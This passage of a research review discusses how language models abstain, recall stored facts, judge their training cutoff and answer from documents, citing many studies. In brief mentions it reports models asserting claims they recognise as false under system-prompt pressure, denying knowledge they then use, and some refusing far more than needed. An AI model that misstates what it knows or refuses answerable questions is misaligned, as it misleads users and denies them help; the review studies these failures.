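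These findings cover short factual questions and models far weaker than today's best. Size may matter, since in three model families the larger model responded more to the threshold when given a probability. OLMo 2 32B was also the only model that Moon reports scoring clearly better under the 0.75 rule than it would have by always abstaining.

### Frontier models and stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues put the same kind of rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, adding it to each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. But as Moon notes, all four would have scored better at 0.75 and 0.9 by abstaining every time. With this scoring, where abstaining earns the threshold *t*, a model's score works out as follows:

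score = t + coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)

A score below *t* therefore means that accuracy on the answered questions was below the threshold. Although the models responded to the rule, more than a quarter of the answers each model gave were wrong at a threshold of 0.75, and more than a tenth were wrong at 0.9.

A stated rule can also make a cautious model answer more often. The cautious GPT-5-thinking-mini became more accurate than o4-mini once the SimpleQA questions included their scoring rule, which at a threshold of zero is an instruction to guess.

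*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) reported much less encouraging results. The researchers told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer a penalty, which they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The models also had to state their confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, the science test GPQA Diamond and the school mathematics set GSM8K. Neither the abstention rate nor the stated confidence changed much as the penalty rose. Explicitly telling the models to abstain if their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

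The researchers then applied the rule themselves, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. The table shows results from Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by one plus the penalty, so a model that always abstains scores 0 and one that is always wrong scores close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, rule applied outside the model |
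|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The outside rule helped every model, so their stated confidence contained information they had not used. But all ten models still scored below zero, and much of the improvement came from answering less. The rule also helps less when a model is very overconfident. With a penalty of 10 points, the rule requires at least 91% confidence to answer, and Qwen3-Next's average stated confidence was above that.

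These results seem to contradict those of Kalai and colleagues, but the studies differ in at least two ways. Kalai and colleagues state the threshold itself, whereas Wang and colleagues state only the penalty and leave the model to work out that a 10-point penalty means a 91% threshold. Kalai and colleagues also tested the companies' leading models of the time on factual recall, while Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller or cheaper models on questions that often require reasoning.

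Moon's results suggest that the effect depends on the model as well as the wording. On a revised version of SimpleQA, with Kalai and colleagues' wording, none of the four small released models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, but the frontier models did. GPT-4o's behaviour, described earlier, lies in between, since it responded to an instructed threshold but was far too cautious.

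The task and the wording clearly matter as well, because GPT-5 mini had very different results in two of the studies. On PopQA, the "I don't know" instruction cut its wrong answers from 52 to 6 per 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, its score implies that it still answered at least 54 of every 100 questions wrongly when the penalty for a mistake was 10 points or more. Humanity's Last Exam is much harder, and its questions may lead the model to work towards an answer in a way that a question about an obscure person doesn't.

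Zong and colleagues found that models reacted strongly to the reward for abstaining and much less to the penalty for mistakes. The threshold in the 2026 wording of Kalai and colleagues is also the reward for abstaining, yet raising it hardly affected Moon's models. Moon's explanation is that models respond to whether abstaining earns anything, but not to how much it earns. This would also help explain the flat results of Wang and colleagues, who offered nothing for abstaining. The explanation is still a conjecture, because no experiment compared all these prompts on the same models and questions.

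### What an operator can do

The easiest step is to give the model an explicit way to abstain, such as "say 'I don't know' if you are unsure". With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered most questions but Llama 3 8B stopped answering, so an operator should repeat the two-stage test on a few hundred questions with known answers to see how many correct answers the instruction suppresses. The test has to use the complete system prompt, because an unrelated request for short replies can undo the instruction's effect.

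Other lines in a system prompt can lead a model to assert claims it recognises as false, which is worse than guessing. This happened with Claude Mythos 5.1 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. An instruction to abstain when unsure doesn't prevent this, because the model isn't short of knowledge.

Writing a confidence threshold into the prompt is unlikely to give precise control over when the model answers. An operator who needs that control can have the model answer every question, obtain a confidence score for each answer, and use software to withhold answers that score below the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold can't increase the share of questions answered.

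The choice of confidence score affects how many of the withheld answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared three scores on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, withholding the same number of answers each time. Of the withheld answers, 59% were wrong with average token probability, 75% with P(True), and 85% with a score that takes more computation and measures how much ten further answers differed in meaning.

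Moon used P(True) and corrected it using questions with known answers, so that a score of 0.75 meant about a 75% chance of being right. The table compares this outside threshold with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 small-model versions.

| Threshold | Coverage: "I abstain" line | Coverage: outside threshold | Accuracy when answering: "I abstain" line | Accuracy when answering: outside threshold |
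|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

Only the outside threshold produced more caution when the operator asked for it. When the required accuracy was 0.5, it scored clearly better than the other method because it let the models answer far more questions while staying well above that accuracy. At 0.75 and 0.9, the models could answer so few questions correctly that neither method scored much better than always abstaining.

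This comparison favors the outside threshold, because Moon corrected the scores using questions from the same two datasets. When Moon made the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the method answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than both the "I abstain" line and always abstaining. Doing worse than always abstaining means that fewer than 75% of its answers were right. Presumably, a given score meant a right answer less often on PopQA's obscure subjects than on TriviaQA's general trivia. When the correction was made on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but did no harm.

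An operator therefore needs labelled questions that resemble those its users ask, and has to collect new ones when the users or their questions change. It may not need many. For the released OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the outside method did worse than always abstaining when Moon corrected the scores with 100 labelled questions, and slightly better with 200. Using all 2,540 improved the result only a little more. Without any correction, the model lost almost 0.9 points per question, where a wrong answer loses 3 points.

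## Can a prompt help a model recall more of what it has learned?

A prompt can help, but changing the wording alone usually adds little. Models recall more when they generate some text before answering, either as thinking or as a recited passage, although they may invent part of that text. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all the facts but could not recall many of them without thinking.

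### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues test storage and recall with different questions. One fact they test is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The storage test gives the model the start of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the club's name. The model has to complete the sentence or, in a second version, answer a question at the end of the passage. The recall test drops the passage and asks four questions, two about where Oasis first played and two about which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is worded the way a user might type it.

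Each model answered every question eight times, and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either storage test, but as known only if it passes all four recall questions. Thinking was always off in the storage tests, because the model might otherwise work out the answer instead of remembering it. The models answered the recall questions both with and without thinking. The 13 models gave more than 4 million answers in total, including answers to some multiple-choice questions.

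The results sort the facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
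| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

GPT-5 had encoded 33.7% of the facts but could not recall them directly. With thinking, it recalled nearly two-thirds of these. The models trained to think recovered 40–65% of such facts, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking therefore seems mostly to help a model recall facts it has already encoded.

Larger models store far more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures rose partly because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored.

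### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are most common for obscure facts and for questions that reverse the order in which Wikipedia presents a fact. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but the difference in recall was much larger. The table gives the share of encoded facts that each model recalled.

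| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 83% | 95% |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74% | 93% |

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest.

All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. When they could choose from four options, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and fail only at recalling it. But a model could also recognise the right answer without a stored link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can check where Oasis first played, using the link in the direction it learned.

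Some facts are also rarer than the rare ones on Wikipedia. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models' recall of scholarly references depends on model size and on how often the topic appears in training data. Small models, and models asked about rare topics, mostly produce made-up references that follow a template. The paper attributes this to limited storage capacity. Both accounts could be right, because a large model may have stored nearly everything in Wikipedia's opening paragraphs and still have no record of an obscure journal article.

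### How much of the gap comes from the test?

The passages in the storage test average 116 words, and some might contain enough clues for a model to infer the missing fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro screen out easy completions, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Only 36% of the candidates passed. One passage in the final set names three founders of the Scottish band Love and Money and breaks off before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson, which nobody could deduce from the rest. But the screening instructions also describe "tennis player" as an excellent completion of a sentence that begins by calling Liam Broady a British professional, and a model could guess that.

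Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, was given the same passages and passed the storage test for only 14% of the facts, so not many of the answers can be obvious. This is a rough check on how many of GPT-5's successes were inferences, because a stronger model is better at guessing as well as remembering. Passages about events after a model's training ended would be a better control, because the model could complete them correctly only by guessing.

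The scoring rules also widen the gap, since a model needs to pass one test out of two to count as having encoded a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model passed each test 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. The real tests are not independent, and the scoring rules can't explain why rare facts are so much harder to recall. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it could answer the direct questions for 83% and the reversed questions for 74%, but both for only about 65%. Someone who asks a single question is therefore less likely to see a recall failure than the headline figure of a third suggests.

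*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents evidence that models store the same fact separately for different kinds of task. If so, a model that can complete a Wikipedia sentence stating a fact may still lack the version it needs to answer a question about that fact. Whether the fact is missing or just out of reach would then depend partly on how those terms are defined.

### When "I don't know" is true of only one question

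These results complicate what it means for a model to admit ignorance. A model that can't say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk is right to reply "I don't know". But if it adds that it has no information about the gig, it may be understating what it has stored, because it might name the club when asked where Oasis first played. It can also overstate its knowledge. After answering the question about Oasis, it might reasonably predict that it can answer the reversed one, and then fail.

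Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference to overall performance in any of 104 comparisons. But overall performance would also stay the same if a new wording made 50 facts accessible and 50 others inaccessible, so an individual "I don't know" could still depend on the wording.

Frontier models could recall between 10% and 20% of the facts only by thinking, so a model might correctly say that it doesn't know a fact with thinking off and then answer correctly with it on. To use thinking efficiently, a model would have to recognise when its direct recall was likely to fail, which is itself a form of self-knowledge.

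The study doesn't show how often models would make such mistakes about themselves. Its prompts asked for the answer only, and its grading ignored abstentions. A model that gave three right answers, one wrong answer and four replies of "I don't know" would score 75% and pass.

### Answers that a model never gives

Some stored facts are even harder to reach. One question in the 2025 study of hidden knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave a probability of 0.76 to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. In 1,000 attempts, the model sometimes produced "Volvo" but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Yet a probe on its activations ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

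The researchers then used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, which raised average accuracy across three open models from 21.2% for the model's default answer to 23.7%. When they added the right answer to the list wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. For many questions, the model could have picked out the right answer but was very unlikely to come up with it. The size of this problem varied between models. The probe measured 57% more knowledge than the best outside measure did for Gemma, but only 14% more for Llama 3 8B.

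In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that many errors begin with the first token of the answer. They tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They started each reply with the first token of the right answer, such as the "O" of "Oasis", and had the model continue. On English questions whose answers were longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token made every model less accurate.

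The hint also carries information (a first letter rules out most bands, for example), so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. The gains were smaller in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, which fits the idea that part of the benefit comes from narrowing the options. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared right first tokens with wrong ones that began the same type of answer and had the same probability under the model. The models continued the right ones with more confidence, so they seem to have some ability to recognise a correct start. But they could rarely find one without the hint. Trying different first characters helped little, because the models preferred their own wrong beginnings.

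### Asking the model to recall

Users who don't know an answer can't supply its first token, so recall prompts ask the model to produce its own cues. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022), a model first recites a relevant passage from memory and then answers the question. The paper reports promising results for three models on three sets of closed-book questions, and finds that several varied recitations can work better than one. Liu and colleagues (2022) had a model write short background statements, added them to the question, and found that this improved accuracy on tests of common sense.

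Weller and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler method of adding a phrase such as "According to Wikipedia" to the prompt. They mainly measured how much of a model's output appeared word for word in the named source. This overlap increased, and accuracy often did too. Overlap is a poor substitute for accuracy because a model can reproduce a sentence from the source that doesn't answer the question. The phrase also doesn't give the model access to Wikipedia, so a reader who sees "according to Wikipedia" in the reply might wrongly assume that the model checked it.

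In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried recitation on newer models. Every method also received up to ten short statements extracted from relevant documents, none of which contained the answer, so the test was not strictly closed-book. The table shows their average results across three sets of single-fact questions.

| | Answers directly | Reasons first | Recites first |
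|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8% | 32.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.8% | 38.7% | 38.4% |

Prompting Qwen2.5-7B, which has no built-in thinking, to reason didn't help, but recitation added 4.5 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's built-in thinking helped about as much as recitation did. Recitation may therefore be most useful for models without built-in thinking, since a thinking model may already recall related material on its own.

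Calderon and colleagues also found that prompting a model to "think step by step" is a weak substitute for training it to think. The prompt made most of the Gemma 3 models more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it consistently. The models trained to think improved on both measures. These models come from different families, so something other than the training could explain the difference.

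The same instruction slightly helps models that already think. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, gave it to four such models and found an average gain of 0.8 percentage points on two sets of factual questions. GPT-5.2 went from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA. By comparison, the three open models scored 6.9 points lower on average when they were prevented from thinking. An operator who wants better recall should therefore check that thinking is on before experimenting with the wording.

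Training improved recall more than the prompt did. Ma and Hewitt rewarded gpt-oss-20b for correct answers to trivia questions, and its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, which asks about more obscure facts, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) suggests one reason. This kind of reinforcement learning works by making a model's rare correct answers more common, so it can't help with a fact that the model never produces.

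### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking seems to help models recall facts even when there is nothing to work out, as in a question about where Oasis first played. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this with models whose thinking can be switched on and off. Thinking raised the chance of getting at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts, in some cases nearly doubling it, so it did more than make already likely answers more likely. The benefit was no larger for questions that required several steps, which suggests that better recall was the main cause.

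Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so it does more processing before it answers if it generates more tokens first. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated until the text was equally long. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. On a second set of factual questions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered and not just the switch to thinking mode.

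With its normal thinking, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the same two sets. Meaningless text therefore provided most of the improvement on a single attempt, although normal thinking still did better when the model had many attempts. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of meaningless text grew with its length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

The content of the thinking helps as well, because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. When it thought, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from its thinking, removed the statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest in a prompt with thinking switched off. The model again answered correctly, but when the prompt contained filler of the same length instead of the facts,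 it named the seventh king.

On both sets of questions, lists of related facts helped considerably more than filler. On the second set, a short list placed in the model's thinking worked as well as the full thinking and used far less computation. This is the best evidence for the idea behind recitation, but the model had chosen the facts during its own thinking, and a prompt that forces it to recite might produce less useful facts.

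### When the recalled text is wrong

A model can make mistakes when it writes its own background material. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 samples of thinking. The table shows the share of final answers that were right.

| | All recalled facts correct | At least one recalled fact wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
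| Second set of questions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Invented facts may well lead the model to a wrong answer, but hard questions would also produce more errors in both the thinking and the answer. The researchers therefore compared samples of thinking about the same question, and those with an invented fact still led to fewer right answers. They plotted each question's success rates with and without an invented fact, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would suggest no effect. However, some of these rates came from only ten samples, and the random error in such small samples flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect, so the slopes are weaker evidence than they appear. An experiment that inserted false facts into otherwise identical thinking would be more convincing.

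Keeping only the samples whose recalled facts were all correct would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But checking the facts requires a search engine, and a user who has one could look up the answer directly. Without one, the user sees recalled facts, some of which may be invented, and their detail can make a wrong answer more persuasive. As described earlier, people trust longer explanations more even when they are no more accurate, and longer thinking can raise a model's stated confidence in wrong answers.

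Thinking can also lead a model to a right answer that it never stored, because the model can make an educated guess. For example, it might recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club where new bands played, and conclude that Oasis played their first show there. That would be right, but the same reasoning would lead to the same answer for many other Manchester bands, and it would be wrong for most of them. Such answers were rare in the study by Calderon and colleagues. They were most common for GPT-5 mini, at 3.2% of all facts, and some of these may be facts that the storage test missed.

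## Does a model know its limits better when given a date or a document?

A date helps only a little. A model can infer from it that it has probably missed recent events, but not which of its facts are out of date. A document helps more, because the model can check whether the text contains the answer. Even so, when the document lacked the answer, five models from 2024 gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of questions.

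### Why a model cannot look up its own cutoff

A model's weights don't record the date its training text ends, so the model can only infer its cutoff from the events it remembers or from what it has read about itself and similar models.

The events a model knows about are a poor guide to when its training text ends, because people go on writing about an event for years. A model trained on text up to June 2026 will have seen much more about 2023 than about May 2026, so its knowledge thins out over many months instead of stopping on one day.

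Old copies of web pages make this worse. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues distinguished the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the source version that a model knows best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023, measured how well open models predicted each version, and took the best-predicted month as the effective cutoff. The RedPajama models were trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia but best predicted the versions from mid-2019.

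The mismatch came from the training data. More than 80% of its Wikipedia text was from versions older than 2023, mostly through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases include a lot of old material. The developers had tried to remove duplicates, but their filters missed many copies, including some that differed only in spacing. Three other models matched their reported date of March 2020 because their training data included that month's copy of Wikipedia three times. All these models are now old, but any developer who trains on years of web archives faces the same problem.

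The effective cutoff can also differ between subjects. Cheng and colleagues imagine someone asking for tax advice from a model whose reported cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

### Do models give the right cutoff?

Most models that get their cutoff wrong give a date that is too early. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models for their cutoffs and then tested them on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as when the actor Adan Canto died. The prompt told the models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. The researchers looked for dates after which a model's scores dropped sharply.

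| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Sharp drops in score | Declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | July 2024 | Mar 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| Grok 3 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 | 32% |

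Of the 23 models whose developers had published a cutoff, 17 gave a date earlier than the published one, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. Several models from different companies gave September 2021, the true cutoff of GPT-3.5, an earlier ChatGPT model. They may have been repeating older chatbots' descriptions of themselves, which appear online. A correct date doesn't prove self-knowledge, since a developer can train a model to give it.

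Models don't always act on the cutoff date they give. gpt-oss-120b put its cutoff at September 2021 but still attempted about two-thirds of the questions about events after September 2023, with an average score of only 0.19 out of 2. *TiEBe* (2025), another test of recall for world events, found the opposite problem in Sabiá-3, which declined to answer unusually often even about events before its reported cutoff.

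The measured dates are uncertain too. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 29% of the questions about events before February 2023 and 47% of those about the next 22 months, so the first drop in its score may partly reflect caution rather than missing knowledge.

The result also depends on the kind of fact. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, although it claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Its developer, Meta, gives a cutoff of December 2023. On the news questions in *LLMLagBench*, the same model's last drop came in September 2023, so no single date describes both results.

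### A correct date and wrong claims about single facts

GPT-5 did much better on the date. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. But its claims about individual facts were often wrong.

Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 a choice of values for each figure, spaced about one typical monthly change apart. In one version of the task, the model just chose a value. In another, each value appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. They excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, which left 1,340 facts and a chance score of about 27%.

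GPT-5 got 76% of these right. The paper compares this with the 38% of facts that GPT-5 claimed to know, but that share comes from the full set of 2,226. On the same 1,340 facts, the published figures imply that it claimed to know about 45%. When it claimed to know a fact, it was right 95% of the time, so the claims were informative. The denials were much less so:

| Facts GPT-5 said it did not know | Right |
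|---|---|
| From before its knowledge ended | 75% |
| From after its knowledge ended | 33% |

For example, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the right one, $55.51.

Picking a price from a list is easier than recalling it to the cent. GPT-5 might not have been able to produce $55.51 without the list, and in that sense its denial would have been correct. The denial is still misleading for anyone testing a model's forecasts on past data, because an answer labelled as a guess may come from memory.

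### What a model knows because the prompt says so

The weights contain neither today's date nor the cutoff, and people may use a model for years after its training. Operators therefore often put both dates in the system prompt. If the prompt gives today's date as 5 December 2026 and the end of reliable knowledge as June 2026, the model can infer that its knowledge is at least five months out of date and doesn't include the winner of a November election. It has no independent way to check either date.

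Knowing the dates helps little if the model doesn't recognize that a question depends on them. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model answered from older American standards and gave no sign that its information might be out of date, although the European Union had set a stricter limit in February 2024. A model with no record of the boxer George Foreman's death in March 2025 may also state as fact that he is alive.

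Users of public chatbots see similar errors. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of those questions. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Many public chatbots can search the web, so these errors may come from old web pages rather than old training data, and the findings are weak evidence about closed-book answers.

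Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that an updated system prompt can give a model information about events after its release. They also warn that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

### Asking a model to forget

Researchers sometimes want a model to answer as if its knowledge ended on an earlier date, so they can test its forecasts on events that have already happened. To comply fully, the model would have to know when each of its facts became available.

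Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried this with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o:

| What the model should ignore | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is the US president, with a cutoff in 2022? | 82.5% |
| A later meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? | 70.0% |
| A later event that affects the answer | When will Tokyo hold the Olympics, with a cutoff in 2018? | 19.2% |

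The right answer to the last question is 2020, because in 2018 nobody knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to recognize without a cue that its answer depends on a later event. The researchers suggest that models fail partly because some training text is undated. Thinking models did much better on these indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding on about 70% and OpenAI's o3 on about 50%.

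Prompting a model to recall a relevant fact before it answers can also help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the pretended cutoff in a sentence, recall a relevant fact with its year, and then answer. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The two extra steps raised the success rate from 72% to 89.5%. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether the prompt also made the model deny events from before the cutoff.

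Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success rate on the indirect questions from 57% to 29%. Asai and colleagues suspect that writing out its reasoning led the model to bring up later events. This may not conflict with the good results of DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which were trained to reason rather than just prompted to.

A model told to assume an earlier date may deny knowing what happened later and still use that knowledge. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume that the date was the end of the month before each figure and to predict the figure. The share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, which fitted the assumed date, since nobody could have known the outcome then. But its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. That was too high to fit the assumed date, because GPT-5 got only 39% right on figures from after its knowledge really ended.

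*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) makes this comparison with nine models and 470 forecasting questions, and concludes that the instruction does not work. If it did, a model would do no better on questions settled before its real cutoff than on those settled afterwards.

### Answering from a document

A document gives the model something to check. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls context sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer, even a false one. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question about which laboratory's Room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error is and why it occurs is relevant but insufficient.

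Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and documents by hand, 63 as sufficient and 52 as insufficient, and tested five models on them.

| | Sufficient: right | Wrong | Abstained | Insufficient: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 14% | 2% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13% | 5% | 23% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 3% | 11% | 10% | 37% | 54% |
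| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 18% | 5% | 8% | 19% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 25% | 3% | 10% | 35% | 56% |

The models all responded to missing information, abstaining far more often when the document lacked the answer. But when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered, it was right about 85% of the time with a sufficient document and 19% with an insufficient one. The sample is small, so each question in the right-hand columns accounts for about two percentage points, and current models may do better.

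Documents also make models abstain less overall. On larger sets of questions, the abstention rate fell from 84% without documents to 52% with them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of this drop may be reasonable, though Joren and colleagues present it as a paradox. Gemini's 100% rate was on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. Without documents, it is reasonable for a model with a training cutoff to decline such questions, and the documents were sufficient to answer 77% of them.

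Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no document and 66.1% with an insufficient one. However, the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those with insufficient documents, and those questions may be harder. Comparing the same questions with and without the document would isolate its effect.

A model need not always abstain when its document is insufficient to answer the question. For example, one question asks which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The document names the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to supply the role from memory. On the larger sets, models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient documents, so an operator who blocked all such answers would lose many correct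 ones. Joren and colleagues instead combined a judgement of whether the document was sufficient with the model's own confidence. For the same share of questions answered, accuracy was usually at least as high as with confidence alone, and in one case more than 10% higher.

### How an unhelpful document can raise confidence

Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, though they didn't measure this.

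A passage on the right subject gives the model plausible answers to copy. Suppose a user asks which station first broadcast *To Serve and Protect*, and the search returns a page about a station that later showed repeats. Because that station's name appears in the prompt, the model is more likely to give it as the answer, whether or not it is correct. Kim and Kang changed only the text before an answer and found that such effects can be strong. Familiar names in the passage might also make the model less likely to decline to answer, as they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An instruction to answer from the document also implies that the document contains the answer.

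None of this gives the model any information about the first broadcast, so its confidence can rise while its accuracy stays the same or even falls. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) reports that longer contexts bring in more irrelevant information, which makes answers worse.

Small models can be badly overconfident even when given relevant passages. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B five Wikipedia passages for each question and took the average token probability as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.15 to 0.51 across three sets of questions. Training that penalised high-confidence errors more heavily than low-confidence ones cut the average calibration error by 30.8%. On one set, Llama's wrong answers fell from about 37 to 12 per 100 questions, while its right answers fell by only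 one.

The main experiments don't separate sufficient passages from insufficient ones, and they include no closed-book test. The models may have learned to check whether a passage contains the answer, or only to recognise difficult questions. These two skills would have different effects if the passages were removed.

### "The document does not say" and "I do not know"

If a model answers "The document does not say", the user can check that claim by searching the text or having another model do so. In the study by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels 93% of the time on whether a document contained enough information to answer the question, without seeing the correct answers.

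"I do not know" is a claim about the model's weights, which nobody can read through like a document. A tester can reword the question, allow more thinking or offer a list of options. If the model then answers correctly again and again, it had stored something about the fact, but if it never does, the fact may be absent or may need a cue the tester didn't think of.

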